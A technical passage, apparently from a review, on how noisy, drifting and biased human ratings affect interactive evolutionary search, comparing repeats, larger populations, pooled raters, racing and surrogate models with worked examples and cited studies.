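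Quiroz and colleagues measured their tenfold reduction in evaluations using judgments that contained no errors. They report no run of the standard interactive genetic algorithm with noise, so it is unclear how much of that reduction would remain with an inconsistent rater.

### Keeping a lucky score

Many programs keep the best candidate found so far, together with its score. The candidate with the top score is usually good, but its score is also likely to include a favourable error. Among nine random strings that a rater scores with an error of 5, the top score averages 60.5. Half of its lead over the mean comes from rating error, so the top-scoring string has only about 55.3 ones.

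Suppose the program stores the score of 60.5 and later produces a string with 58 ones. The new string is better, but it beats the stored score only if the rater overrates it by enough, which happens 31% of the time. If the rater scored both strings afresh, the new string would win 65% of the time.

Stored scores can also make a search look successful when it has made no progress. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two programs that evolve AI agents. Each program accepts a new version of an agent if it scores better than the current one on a set of tasks. No person judges the agents, but the scores are still noisy because an agent's success varies between attempts and the programs tried each task only once. During eight runs of each program, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers retested every version with eight attempts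 per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The programs had kept versions that scored well by luck, and some of the agents had probably got worse.

The same problem arises when a run ends. *Using genetic algorithms to find a globally optimal solution* notes that a program returning the candidate with the highest observed score may miss the true best one, even if the last population contains it.

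In some cases, however, storing the first score does no harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a program with one parent and one child, which keeps the child if its score is at least as high as the parent's. The problem is LeadingOnes, where a string's score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. In the paper's noise model, a random bit sometimes flips just before the program counts. If the fourth bit flips, the string scores 8.

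A program that stores a false score of 8 for the parent will reject most later candidates, but mutation can produce 11111111, whose true score is 8. The search then continues from a correct score. A program that rescores the parent each time loses progress more often, because each new score is another chance to underrate a good parent and replace it with a worse child. Antipov and Doerr prove that the search can succeed without rescoring even if a fixed share of scores is wrong. With rescoring, the share of wrong scores it can tolerate shrinks rapidly as the strings get longer.

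This result depends on the kind of error. A bit flip produces a score that is the true score of some string, so the search can eventually reach a string that matches it. A rater's error can give a string with 98 ones a score of 103, which is no string's true score. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) gives this reason for doubting that its own results, which also assume bit flips, would hold for errors added to the score. Antipov and Doerr's proof is therefore not a reliable guide for an IEC program that stores old scores.

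### Drift and bias

Random error slows the search but does not give it a wrong target. Drift and bias can do that.

A shift in the rater's scale matters when the program compares new scores with stored ones. Suppose the stored score is again 60.5 and the rater has since become 3 points stricter. The newcomer with 58 ones wins only 14% of the time, down from 31%. If the rater had become 3 points more generous, it would win 54% of the time. Old champions are therefore harder to replace when the rater becomes stricter, and too easy to replace when the rater becomes more generous. Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, add that scores given relative to the current screen act as noise when a model is trained on them, even if the rater has made no mistakes.

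The search has difficulty recovering when the rater's taste changes. By the tenth generation, every candidate may have the same value for a gene, and the rater may no longer like that value. Selection cannot favour an alternative that has disappeared, and crossover cannot recreate it, so it can return only through mutation or new random candidates.

Bias sends the search towards the wrong target. Suppose a rater counting ones in a string of 100 positions always misreads the same 20, taking zeros for ones and ones for zeros. In the first generation, the search makes 60% of the progress it would make with a perfect rater, about the same as with a random error of 6.7. An experimenter who looked only at early progress could not tell the two apart. A large enough population can still approach 100 ones despite random error, but with this bias, larger populations and longer sessions only bring the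 search closer to a string with 80 ones and 20 zeros. The rater would give that string a perfect score of 100 and the ideal string a score of 80.

### Takagi's claim

In his 2001 survey, Takagi wrote that evolutionary search is robust to noise and that fluctuations in people's judgments have little influence on it. He based this on simulations with measured human fluctuations, reported in three papers that he and his colleagues Ohya and Ohsaki published between 1996 and 1998.

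The noise in those simulations came from one person's repeated scores for a fixed set of faces, which is a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. Those scores also could not show how that person would have judged the more similar faces late in a search. The simulated rater scored every face in each generation, so one error changed the fitness of one face, whereas one wrong pick in Quiroz's program misdirects a whole population.

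Quiroz's results agree with Takagi's for small errors. With a random display and an error of 1, the search keeps about 90% or more of its gain, and few raters would notice the loss. With an error of 2, it loses a quarter of the gain when the program breeds for five generations per pick, and half if the program shows only the fittest strings. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested three algorithms by adding random errors to the values behind a simulated decision maker's preferences. All three were fairly robust to moderate noise, but their results generally got worse as the noise increased.

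A short session ends before the candidates become very similar, which keeps the rater's errors relatively small, but it also leaves the search little time to recover from a bad pick.

### Convergence with a rational user

In *Fitness Noise in Interactive Evolutionary Computation and the Convergence Robustness*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2006) prove two theorems, one with a strong condition and one with a weak condition. The theorems imply that noise from a "rational user" will not prevent the search from converging to the best candidates, which seems to support Takagi.

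The theorems depend on which candidates dominate which others, and Hao and colleagues treat effective rescaling of the scores as a case of the weak condition. A rater who marks three posters 5, 4 and 2 on one occasion and 4, 3 and 1 on another has changed every score but kept the order, so a search that uses only the order would choose the same parents both times. If "rational" means that the better candidate is still ranked higher, the conclusion is unsurprising. It also does not cover the rater who reverses 24% of the pairs with a gap of 2, though such a rater may still be rational in the everyday sense.

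Hao and colleagues also treat the user's preference as the true fitness. By that definition, a lasting preference for red posters is part of the target, and a change of taste moves the target without adding noise. This makes sense for someone designing a poster for their own wall. It is less helpful when the rater is supposed to judge something else, such as how clearly a hearing aid transmits speech, but keeps choosing the louder setting.

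Convergence also describes where a search ends up, not how soon it gets there. For strings of 100 bits with a 10% chance of a bit flip at each evaluation, Antipov and Doerr prove that the search succeeds within about 13,600 evaluations on average. This is fast for their purposes, because the number grows with string length at the same rate as it would without noise, but an IEC rater stops after a few hundred judgments at most.

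An experimenter can check whether Takagi's claim holds for a particular rater by having them score a screen from late in the search twice, with other work in between. If a one-point difference in the first scores predicts a 0.8-point difference in the second, random error reduces that generation's progress by about 11%. If it predicts a 0.3-point difference, the reduction is 45%. A uniform shift in the scale does not affect this slope. A change of taste lowers it, so the experimenter should first rule that out by comparing repeats at short and long intervals.

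## Reducing random error with repeats, larger populations and more raters

Asking a rater the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces random error. If a rater scores a poster k times and the errors are independent, the average has an error of σ/√k, so four scores halve the error. With pairwise choices, the program can take the majority. A rater who picks the wrong poster with probability e produces a wrong majority of three with probability

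3e²(1 − e) + e³

Taking the majority of three independent judgments reduces a 20% error rate to 10.4%, but it requires three times as many judgments, and a long interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) session has only about 200.

In practice, a person's repeated answers are not independent. If a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it half the time, the majority of three is wrong 17.6% of the time. The mean is also sensitive to slips. If a rater scores a poster 6, 6 and then 1 because of a stray click, the mean is 4.3 but the median is still 6. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* cites a proof that using the median instead of the mean can greatly reduce the number of repeats a search needs.

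### Repeats or more candidates

Suppose a session has ten screens with 20 judgments each. On each screen, the rater could score 20 candidates once, 10 candidates twice or five candidates four times. A larger group is more likely to contain an outstanding candidate, while repeats make it easier to recognise one. If the program breeds only from the candidate with the highest average score, that candidate's expected true lead over the population mean is

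lead = E × s × s/√(s² + σ²/k)

where s is the spread of true values and E is the expected lead, in standard deviations, of the best of n random draws. E is 1.87 for 20 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 1.16 for five. The table gives the lead in units of s.

| Rater's error | 20 candidates, once | 10 candidates, twice | 5 candidates, four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 1.67 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
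| Equal to the spread | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Twice the spread | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Five times the spread | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Scoring each candidate several times is better than scoring more candidates once only when the random error in a single score is well above the spread in the candidates' true quality. For example, scoring seven candidates three times each is better than scoring 21 once if the error is more than 1.65 times the spread. If the program breeds from the top two candidates instead of one, the error has to be more than 2.9 times the spread.

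If the rater scores one screen twice, these thresholds correspond to a slope between first and second scores of less than 0.27 with one parent, or 0.10 with two. The lowest slope in the beauty ratings that Pombo and colleagues collected was 0.45, for near-identical fashion shots, so even there scoring more candidates once is the better choice. Raters' memory of their first scores inflates these slopes somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion for two parents.

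### Repeats or more generations

When the screen has no room for more candidates, the alternative to repeats is more generations, and repeats do even worse in this comparison. Scoring every candidate k times multiplies the progress per generation by at most √k but divides the number of generations in the session by k.

The same is true of pairs. Suppose a search moves one step forward for each right answer and one step back for each wrong one. With an error rate of 20%, 200 single answers give 160 steps forward and 40 back, for a net gain of 120. If each step instead follows the majority of three answers, the same 200 answers allow only 66 steps, about 59 forward and seven back, for a net gain of 52.

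This assumes that later answers can undo a mistake, which is not always possible. A wrong answer in a knockout eliminates a good candidate, and a mistake in the final choice can't be corrected because no screen follows it. Repeats are more useful in both cases.

### From large populations to a screen of 20

Researchers have studied this trade-off at least since Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette's *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* (1988). Later work explains why larger populations often win. Arnold and Beyer, in *On the Effects of Outliers on Evolutionary Optimization*, analyse a search that averages the settings of its μ best candidates and adds random changes to this average to make the next generation. For normally distributed errors, the progress in one generation is

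progress = m c / √(1 + σ²/m²) − m²/(2μ)

where m is the size of the random changes and c is the average lead of the chosen parents under perfect judgment. (The formula measures progress, m and σ in units that depend on the distance to the target and the number of design parameters.) The first term is the gain from selection. The second is the damage from random changes that have nothing to do with quality. These changes differ from parent to parent, so averaging μ parents divides the damage by μ. The search can then take larger steps, which makes the candidates easier to tell apart.

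In Arnold and Beyer's comparison, each generation had 40 evaluations. Choosing 12 parents from 40 candidates scored once each was more efficient than choosing six from 20 scored twice or three from 10 scored four times. The advantage remained when extreme errors were so common that averaging repeated scores did not help.

The formula also favours scoring each candidate once when the population is small enough for a person to judge on one screen. With 20 judgments, an error of 4 and the best step size for each method, choosing six parents from 20 candidates scored once gives a progress of 2.7, compared with 0.9 for choosing three from 10 candidates scored twice. With a single parent, however, scoring 20 candidates once produces no progress at any step size, and scoring 10 twice produces a little. A single-parent search has to take small steps because larger ones do more damage, so its candidates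 differ by much less than the rater's error.

The formula is exact only for designs with a very large number of parameters, so the threefold advantage is a rough guide. Breeding from several parents is still a good idea when the screen shows only a few candidates. Arnold and Beyer found that the best share of candidates to keep as parents rises from about 27% without noise to 50% when noise is almost too strong for any progress. On a screen of 20 candidates, that means five to ten parents. *On the Benefits of Distributed Populations for Noisy Optimization* (2003) also reports that keeping several candidates instead of only the best helps when scores are noisy, but not when they are exact.

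Automatic control of the step size is riskier. *Efficiency and Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μI,λ)-ES in a Noisy Environment* tested two common methods and found both prone to failure when scores were noisy. An IEC program can avoid this by letting the rater set the amount of mutation, as Bontrager's system does with a slider.

In theory, a search can make progress at any noise level if the population is large enough, but a screen of 20 candidates is too small to provide this benefit. The Onemax search that needs 400 candidates when the error is 5 needs only 300 if each is scored twice, but that takes 600 judgments per generation.

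Proofs about running time show that adding repeats can shorten or lengthen a search. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) studied a single-parent search on the LeadingOnes problem. As the number of repeats increases, the running time falls from exponential in the string length, which is impractical for long strings, to polynomial, then becomes exponential again. They also give examples in which a larger population succeeds but no fixed number of repeats does.

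These proofs are about reaching the perfect string, which an IEC session doesn't need to do. Earlier work guarantees that single-parent search keeps its noise-free speed on a 100-bit Onemax problem, but only if the rater's error is below roughly 0.2. The simulation by Quiroz and colleagues stopped after 20 picks, and under favourable settings an error of 1 still left about 90% of the gain.

A search can also average out errors over successive questions without repeating any question. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, describe an algorithm that randomly changes its current setting, asks which version is better and uses the answer to estimate which way to move. They prove that it settles at a point where small changes bring no further improvement, if the sizes of the test changes and steps suit the problem. The proof does not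 show that 200 answers would be enough.

### Asking again only where it matters

Repeating every question wastes judgments on easy ones. A program can instead ask twice and ask a third time only if the answers disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three, but at an error rate of 20% it needs only 2.3 answers on average. Another rule is to continue until one candidate leads by two answers. The table gives each rule's final error rate, with the average number of answers in brackets.

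| Rule | Easy pair, 5% error | Moderate pair, 20% error | Lookalikes, 40% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% (1) | 20% (1) | 40% (1) |
| Majority of three, stopping early | 0.7% (2.1) | 10.4% (2.3) | 35% (2.5) |
| Lead by two | 0.3% (2.2) | 5.9% (2.9) | 31% (3.8) |

The last column shows why a comparison isn't worth repeating just because the candidates are close. Comparisons between candidates that look alike take the most answers and improve the least, and a mistake matters little if the candidates really are almost equal. A repeat is most useful when the difference is about as large as the rater's error and the answer decides which candidate becomes a parent. The order of the two candidates makes no difference if both will become parents anyway.

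Racing algorithms apply this idea to a whole group. To choose μ parents from n candidates, a race goes through these steps:

1. The rater scores every candidate once.
2. The program calculates each candidate's average score and an interval around it, such as ±σ/√k after k scores.
3. If a candidate's interval lies entirely above those of at least n − μ others, the program selects it and stops asking about it.
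4. If its interval lies entirely below those of at least μ others, the program rejects it.
5. The rater scores the undecided candidates again, and the program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has μ parents or uses up its allowance. In that case, it fills the remaining places by average score.

Suppose a program needs two parents from six posters and the rater's error is 0.5. The first marks are A 7, B 5, C 5, D 4, E 2 and F 2. The program selects A and rejects E and F immediately. The rater then gives B another 5 and C and D a 4 each. B now averages 5 ± 0.35 and D 4 ± 0.35, so the program rejects D. After a third round, with 5 for B and 4 for C, the intervals for B and C no longer overlap and B becomes the second parent. The race took 11 judgments, compared with 18 for scoring every poster three times. Intervals this narrow often miss the true score, but wider ones would take more judgments.

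In *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used races to select policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. They adjusted the number of trial runs for each policy separately, so that the scores were only as accurate as the ranking required. This made learning faster and more robust. Human judgments are harder to collect than trial runs on a computer, and a person asked to repeat a judgment may remember their previous answer.

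*Preference-based reinforcement learning* describes a race that uses only pairwise comparisons. Such a race is closely related to the duelling bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses two options, learns only which one wins, and tries to find the best option in few comparisons. Some methods look for the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most other options.

The guarantees for such methods require too many comparisons for an IEC session. One common confidence interval, the Hoeffding bound, extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) on each side of the observed win rate after k comparisons, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, even a rater who always gives the same answer must judge a pair eight times before the interval excludes 50%. Judging all 190 pairs on a screen of 20 eight times each takes 1,520 answers. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with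 Dueling Bandits* (2018), the number of comparisons in the early preference-based races grows with the square of the number of candidates, because these methods make no assumptions about how preferences for different pairs are related.

Assuming that a rater has a single consistent ranking reduces the number of questions needed, because preferring A to B and B to C then implies preferring A to C. *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits* (2020) discusses methods that make this assumption, but the assumption fails for a rater who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) warns that treating every candidate as a separate option becomes inefficient in large populations.

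### Dividing up 200 judgments

A reasonable plan for one rater is to score 16 new candidates on each of ten screens, which takes 160 judgments. After each of the first nine screens, the rater also makes three side-by-side comparisons among the candidates closest to the cutoff for becoming parents. Because these 27 comparisons differ from the scoring task, the rater's memory influences them less than it would influence repeated scores. At the end, the rater compares the best four candidates in all six pairs, twice each. The total is 199 judgments, which leaves one from a budget of 200 to break a tie.

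In this plan, the only hidden repeats for measuring consistency are in the final comparison. An experimenter who needs more can make room for them by using fewer screens. The answers to those repeats can also make the scores of the candidates involved more accurate, if the program uses every answer rather than only the most favorable ones.

### Pooling several raters

Several raters can provide more judgments without tiring one person, and their random errors cancel as they do across independent repeats. Raters who work separately also can't remember one another's answers. But raters may want different things, and averaging treats differences in taste as error.

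Whether this matters depends on who the design is for. Let τ be the standard deviation of people's personal tastes around the group average. If the aim is to please the group on average, the average of m random members' scores has an error of √((τ² + σ²)/m), which shrinks as more people take part. If the design is for one person, the average of m other people's scores has an error of

√(τ² + (τ² + σ²)/m)

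which never falls below τ. With a τ of 1 point and a σ of 0.64, five other raters have an error of 1.13 points, while a single score from the person in question has an error of 0.64.

In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) had five people score 15 images per generation from 1 to 10 for 25 generations, and used each image's average score as its fitness. Average fitness rose throughout the run, although the scores for some images spanned the whole scale. One image's scores had a standard deviation of 3.38, so their average had a standard error of about 1.5 points. We can't tell from these scores alone how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

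Hall and Yaman then asked 31 other people to choose between ten of the best evolved images and random ones. These people preferred the evolved images in 60% of comparisons, compared with 49% for images from a search guided by an automatic aesthetic score. This suggests that they shared some of the original raters' preferences. The study had no search with a single rater, so it does not show that pooling improved the result. The significance test also treated all 310 answers as independent, though each person gave ten.

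Averaging worked less well in preliminary tests by Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk five cents to rate a screen of nine images from 1 to 5, with five people per screen and ten generations per run. Many interesting images were divisive, so averaging favoured images that most people found merely acceptable. Suppose five raters give these marks:

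| Poster | Marks | Average | Raters who like it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 5, 5, 1 | 2.6 | 2 |

Averaging puts B first, although only one rater likes it best. Lehman and Miikkulainen instead gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of raters who rated it highest, so A and C would each get 40% and B 20%. In ten runs that started from computer-selected images, other paid raters scored the final favourites significantly higher than the initial ones. The method did better than averaging in a preliminary comparison, but they give no figures for it. The program can also still cross A with C and produce something that neither group likes.

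Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes (2006), in *Conflict Resolution and a Framework for Collaborative Interactive Evolution*, tested four ways of merging conflicting requests. In two successive groups of about ten people, each person designed a fictional character with 12 traits, such as a hat, a hair style and a level of curiosity, each with eight options. One method averaged the option numbers for each trait, so if half the group asked for hat 1 and half for hat 7, everyone would get hat 4. Another used the most popular option for each trait. The other two used a genetic algorithm to search for a compromise. One scored characters by how many requests they matched, and the other also rewarded characters that included at least a little of what each person wanted.

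The participants then voted on six characters, four of which came from the genetic algorithm. These four received 70% of the votes in the first group and 67% in the second. Szumlanski and colleagues conclude that evolution performed better than averaging and popularity combined. However, random voting would also have given the four evolved characters 67%, so the votes are no evidence that the evolved compromises were better.

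Raters do not have to agree on one result. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the website Picbreeder, where users evolve their own pictures from screens of 15 and publish them for others to develop further. A divisive picture can continue to evolve if just one person wants to work on it. This suits exploration, but a group that has to choose one logo or one car body still needs a way to settle its differences.

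An experimenter can decide whether to pool scores by having every rater score the same ten candidates twice, with other work in between. If raters disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with their own earlier scores, the differences are mostly error and the scores can safely be averaged. If they disagree with each other much more than that and fall into groups with opposite favourites, each group should have its own search. With only a few raters, the groups may be too unclear to separate.

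### Bias and drift that raters share

Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs from one judgment to the next. If every rater overrates red posters by b points, the typical error in an average of m scores for a red poster is

√(b² + σ²/m)

With a bias of 0.5 and a random error of 0.64, one score has a typical error of 0.81 points. Averaging nine scores reduces this to 0.54, but no number of raters can bring it below 0.5. Majority voting can make the result worse. If a bias causes people to choose the wrong poster 60% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time.

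Averaging across raters can cancel biases that differ between them. If one person overrates red and another overrates blue, their average may be fair. But if ten people all prefer the louder recording, their average will still favor it. A larger population does not remove this shared bias either, as with the misread bits on Onemax.

Fixed errors are less harmful when they are unrelated to a candidate's features. In what theorists call frozen noise, each candidate receives a random error once, before the search begins, and keeps it in every evaluation. Repeats cannot reduce such errors, but *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* notes in its review of earlier work that some evolutionary algorithms can still search efficiently. A preference for red does more harm because red candidates pass both their colour and their inflated scores to their offspring.

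Averaging doesn't remove drift that affects all the raters in the same way. Five people who watch the same search improve may all become a point stricter, which lowers their average by a point. Replacing raters during the search avoids some of this drift. In Lehman and Miikkulainen's image experiments, 419 of the 620 participants judged only one screen, so they could not grow stricter from one screen to the next. But they made all their judgments on their first screen, when people are least consistent, and a newcomer may still score each image relative to the others beside it.

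## Fitting a model to uncertain and contradictory answers

A surrogate is a model fitted to the rater's past judgments. It reduces random error by making better use of existing judgments, whereas repeats and extra raters reduce it by adding more. If ten blue posters have scored higher than ten similar red ones, the rater probably prefers blue, even though each score on its own is unreliable. The program can then predict scores for posters nobody has judged.

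Suppose a poster's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of its five genes, and a rater scores 40 posters with a random error of σ. Least-squares regression finds the six numbers that minimise the squared differences between predictions and scores. In general, with n scores and p fitted numbers, the typical error in the predictions for the scored posters is

σ√(p/n)

or 0.39σ in this case. To get the same accuracy from repeats alone, the rater would have to score every poster six or seven times.

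The formula holds only if value is a weighted sum. If red lettering improves white posters and ruins green ones, a simple sum will consistently score many posters too high or too low. A more flexible model can represent such combinations, but it can also learn the rater's mistakes. With 40 adjustable numbers, it can reproduce all 40 scores exactly, including those from stray clicks. Both kinds of surrogate also learn the rater's biases, and the program may apply them to thousands of posters the rater never sees.

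### From pairwise answers to a synthetic fitness

Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, built a surrogate for interactive genetic algorithms (iGAs) from pairwise choices alone. Goldberg and colleagues give the steps in their patent:

1. The program creates a set of random candidates, such as eight, and the rater judges them in a knockout tournament.
2. The program builds the same graph of winners and losers as for κ and removes the oldest answer in any cycle. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have a known order and others do not.
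3. For each candidate, the program counts how many others it dominates (δ), meaning those it can reach by following the arrows, and how many dominate it (φ).
4. It combines the two counts to put all the candidates in a full order.
5. A regression model learns to predict a candidate's place in this order from its genes. Its predictions are the "synthetic fitness".
6. A computer search looks for genes with a high synthetic fitness.
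7. The next knockout mixes equal numbers of these new candidates and earlier ones, and the program returns to step 2.

In the earlier knockout, poster A beats B, C and E; C beats D; E beats F and G; and G beats H. Subtracting φ from δ is a simple way to combine the counts.

| Poster | A | E | C | B | G | D | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominates (δ) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
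| Dominated by (φ) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| δ − φ | 7 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Posters B, D and F all lost their first match, but B ranks above the other two because it lost to A, the eventual winner. A single mistaken choice can move A from first place to last. If the rater picks B over A by mistake, B then loses to C, and C loses to E, A dominates no other poster and has three above it.

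The regression in step 5 can partly repair this. Llorà's group used support vector regression, which in its linear form predicts a rank f(x) = w·x + b from the genes x and chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

½|w|² + C Σ max(0, |rank − f(x)| − ε)

Prediction errors smaller than ε carry no penalty, and the penalty for larger ones grows in proportion to their size. In least squares, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so one badly wrong rank has more influence on the fit. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between small weights and a close fit. If A shares most of its genes with posters that did well, the model will predict a better rank for A than the last place it received.

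Goldberg and colleagues require a synthetic fitness to keep the rater's order and extend it to new candidates. Averaging the scores of the nearest neighbours can fail at both. In their example, candidates at positions 40, 42 and 45 on a line have fitnesses equal to their positions. Averaging all three gives a new candidate at position 41 a fitness of 42.3, which ranks it above the one at 42. An average also can't exceed the best score so far, so it can't guide a search to anything better. A linear model can meet both requirements if each gene contributes independently. Otherwise the regression may need a curved function that includes combinations of genes.

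For step 6, the program uses a compact genetic algorithm, which stores a probability for each bit instead of a population. Every probability starts at 50%. The program draws two strings from these probabilities and finds which has the higher synthetic fitness. Wherever the strings differ, it moves the probability slightly towards the winner's bit. It can repeat this thousands of times while the rater waits a moment for the next screen.

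The group tested the method on Onemax with one person, who had no experience of evolutionary search and did not know what the problem was. This person completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths, from 4 to 32 bits. According to the patent, the method reduced the number of judgments by a factor of three to seven.

The comparison was with a theoretical prediction for an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm, not with runs by the same person. Onemax also suits the method unusually well because a linear model can represent it exactly. The experiment did not vary the rater's error, so it shows how much effort a surrogate can save in a favourable case but not how well it handles contradictory answers. The speech-tuning experiment, in which listeners needed about half as many comparisons, is a better guide to real design tasks.

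### Scores with stated uncertainty

A rater who thinks an outfit deserves between 600 and 800 out of 1,000 usually has to choose one number, which doesn't record the uncertainty. In *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual's Uncertain Fitness*, Gong, Sun and Yuan let the rater enter the whole range with two sliders. Their program treats every value in the range as equally likely.

Suppose outfit A gets a range of 600 to 800 and outfit B gets 500 to 700. B can only be better if both true values lie in the overlap from 600 to 700, and then it is better half the time. The probability that B beats A is

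(overlap)² / (2 × width of A × width of B) = 100² / (2 × 200 × 200) = 12.5%

The calculation is slightly different if one range lies inside the other. If A's range is 600 to 700 and B's is 500 to 900, B has a 50% chance of lying above 700, where it certainly wins, and a 25% chance of lying between 600 and 700, where it wins half the time. Its total chance of winning is 62.5%.

When the two outfits compete to become a parent, the program draws the winner at random with these probabilities. In the first example, B becomes the parent one time in eight, although A's midpoint is 100 points higher. The chosen parent's midpoint is therefore 12.5 points lower on average than if the program always took A, but the population keeps more variety, which helps if the rater was wrong about B.

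Gong and colleagues also tried fuzzy scores. The rater moves one slider to a central value c and chooses "about", "close to" or "very close to", which set a width σ of 60, 40 or 20. Each possible fitness f then has a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

membership = exp(−½ ((f − c)/σ)²)

To compare two fuzzy scores, the program turns each into a range by keeping the values whose membership is at least α, then applies the interval method. It starts α at 0.5 and raises it by 0.05 each generation, so the ranges shrink. "About 650" beats "about 700" 21% of the time at first, 10% of the time after five generations and never after ten. By then α is 1 and each range is a single point, so the stated uncertainty no longer affects the search.

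Users tested the methods by combining coats and skirts into an outfit they liked. Each screen showed eight outfits, and each method had eight runs.

| Type of score | Outfits judged in all runs | Time per outfit | Runs finished within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 459 | 5.8 seconds | 2 |
| Interval | 444 | 5.7 seconds | 4 |
| Fuzzy | 479 | 4.0 seconds | 7 |

Fuzzy scores made each judgment quicker but did not reduce the number of judgments. The advantage probably came from users not having to find an exact number. There is no evidence here that drawing parents at random improved the search. A test that added the three phrases but still compared only the central values would have shown whether it did.

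It is also unclear whether the stated ranges matched the raters' real errors. Over 15 generations in a set of 20 runs, the average width fell from 627 to 147 points. Gong and colleagues conclude that the users' understanding became clearer, but the scale's upper limit of 1,000 explains part of the fall. The average midpoint rose from 513 to 826, and a range centred on 826 can be at most 348 points wide. As the beauty ratings showed, people make more errors when candidates look alike, so a rater may be giving narrower ranges while becoming less accurate. Before relying on the ranges, an experimenter should show some outfits again and check that scores with wide ranges change more than scores with narrow ones.

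### Giving noisy scores less weight

A surrogate can use stated uncertainty to decide how far to trust each score. Gaussian processes suit this purpose because they can give every score its own error and report how uncertain each prediction is. They assume that similar candidates tend to have similar values. With a single score that is y points above average, the predicted lead of another candidate is

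ρ × y × s²/(s² + σ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' values, s is the spread of values and σ is the error in the score. Suppose that y is 2, s is 1 and ρ is 0.8. If the score's error is 0.64, the model predicts that the second candidate is 1.1 points above average. If the error is 2, it predicts only 0.3. With many scores, the model combines them in the same spirit, relying most on accurate scores for similar candidates.

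Sun, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Weighted Multi-output Gaussian Process-based Surrogate of Interactive Genetic Algorithm*, fitted a Gaussian process to the upper and lower ends of raters' ranges. They assumed that people are surest about what they love or hate, and estimated the noise in each score as

noise = width of the range / distance of its midpoint from the average midpoint

The program rescales these figures so that the cleanest score gets R = 0 and the noisiest gets R = 1, and weights each score by e^(−R). The noisiest score counts 37% as much as the cleanest. Scores more than four generations old get the lowest weight however noisy they are, and the program drops them after eight generations.

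The formula can overstate noise in the middle of the scale. An outfit with a range of only 20 points, one point from the average, gets a noise of 20, although the rater was quite sure that it was average. This high value also distorts the weights of other outfits. For example, an outfit with a range of 200 points, 50 points from the average, has a noise of 4. If the cleanest score has a noise of 0.33, this outfit's relative weight is 0.37 when it is the noisiest in the set, but 0.83 when the first outfit is added.

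The weighting slightly reduced the typical prediction error, from 34.1 to 30.6, in a test on a mathematical function with artificial noise. Ten people then used four versions of the program to find a specified outfit or a close match.

| Version | Outfits judged or corrected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval scores, no surrogate | 349 | 18 min 50 s |
| Neural network surrogate | 115 | 8 min 41 s |
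| Gaussian process, equal weights | 45 | 6 min 32 s |
| Gaussian process, weighted scores | 34.5 | 5 min 28 s |

Most of the reduction came from the surrogate and the larger population it allowed, 200 outfits instead of 10. Weighting accounted for the final drop from 45 outfits to 34.5, but the test did not separate the effect of noise from that of age.

The tenfold drop in judgments also overstates the saving in effort, because users still have to check all the surrogate's predicted scores to correct the ones that look wrong. Time is a better measure, and it fell by a factor of 3.4. The test left out changes of taste, because everyone was looking for a specified outfit.

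### Yang and Tian's three phases

If raters are inconsistent at the start of a session and again when they tire, a program could use the number of judgments so far to estimate the error in the next one. Yang and Tian (2019), in *Combining Users' Cognition Noise with Interactive Genetic Algorithms and Trapezoidal Fuzzy Numbers*, divide a session into an unfamiliar phase, a stable phase and a fatigued phase. The first ends after N_c judgments and the last begins after N_f. If the rater has already judged N designs, the model's noise is

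- unfamiliar: δ = σ + k₁ × (N_c − N)/N_c × e^(−N/N_c)
- stable: δ = σz
- fatigued: δ = k₂ × e^(−N_f/N) × z

where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution. In their experiment, σ was 0.05 and both k₁ and k₂ were 0.5. The program uses scores from the stable phase unchanged and multiplies the others by 1 − δ.

To find the thresholds, the program compares how similar two designs' colours are with how similar their scores are. If the two roughly agree, it assumes the rater is in the stable phase. But a rater who likes a red design and a blue one equally would look inconsistent by this test. The paper also prints the same condition for the fatigued phase as for the stable one, although by its own description the fatigued condition should be the opposite.

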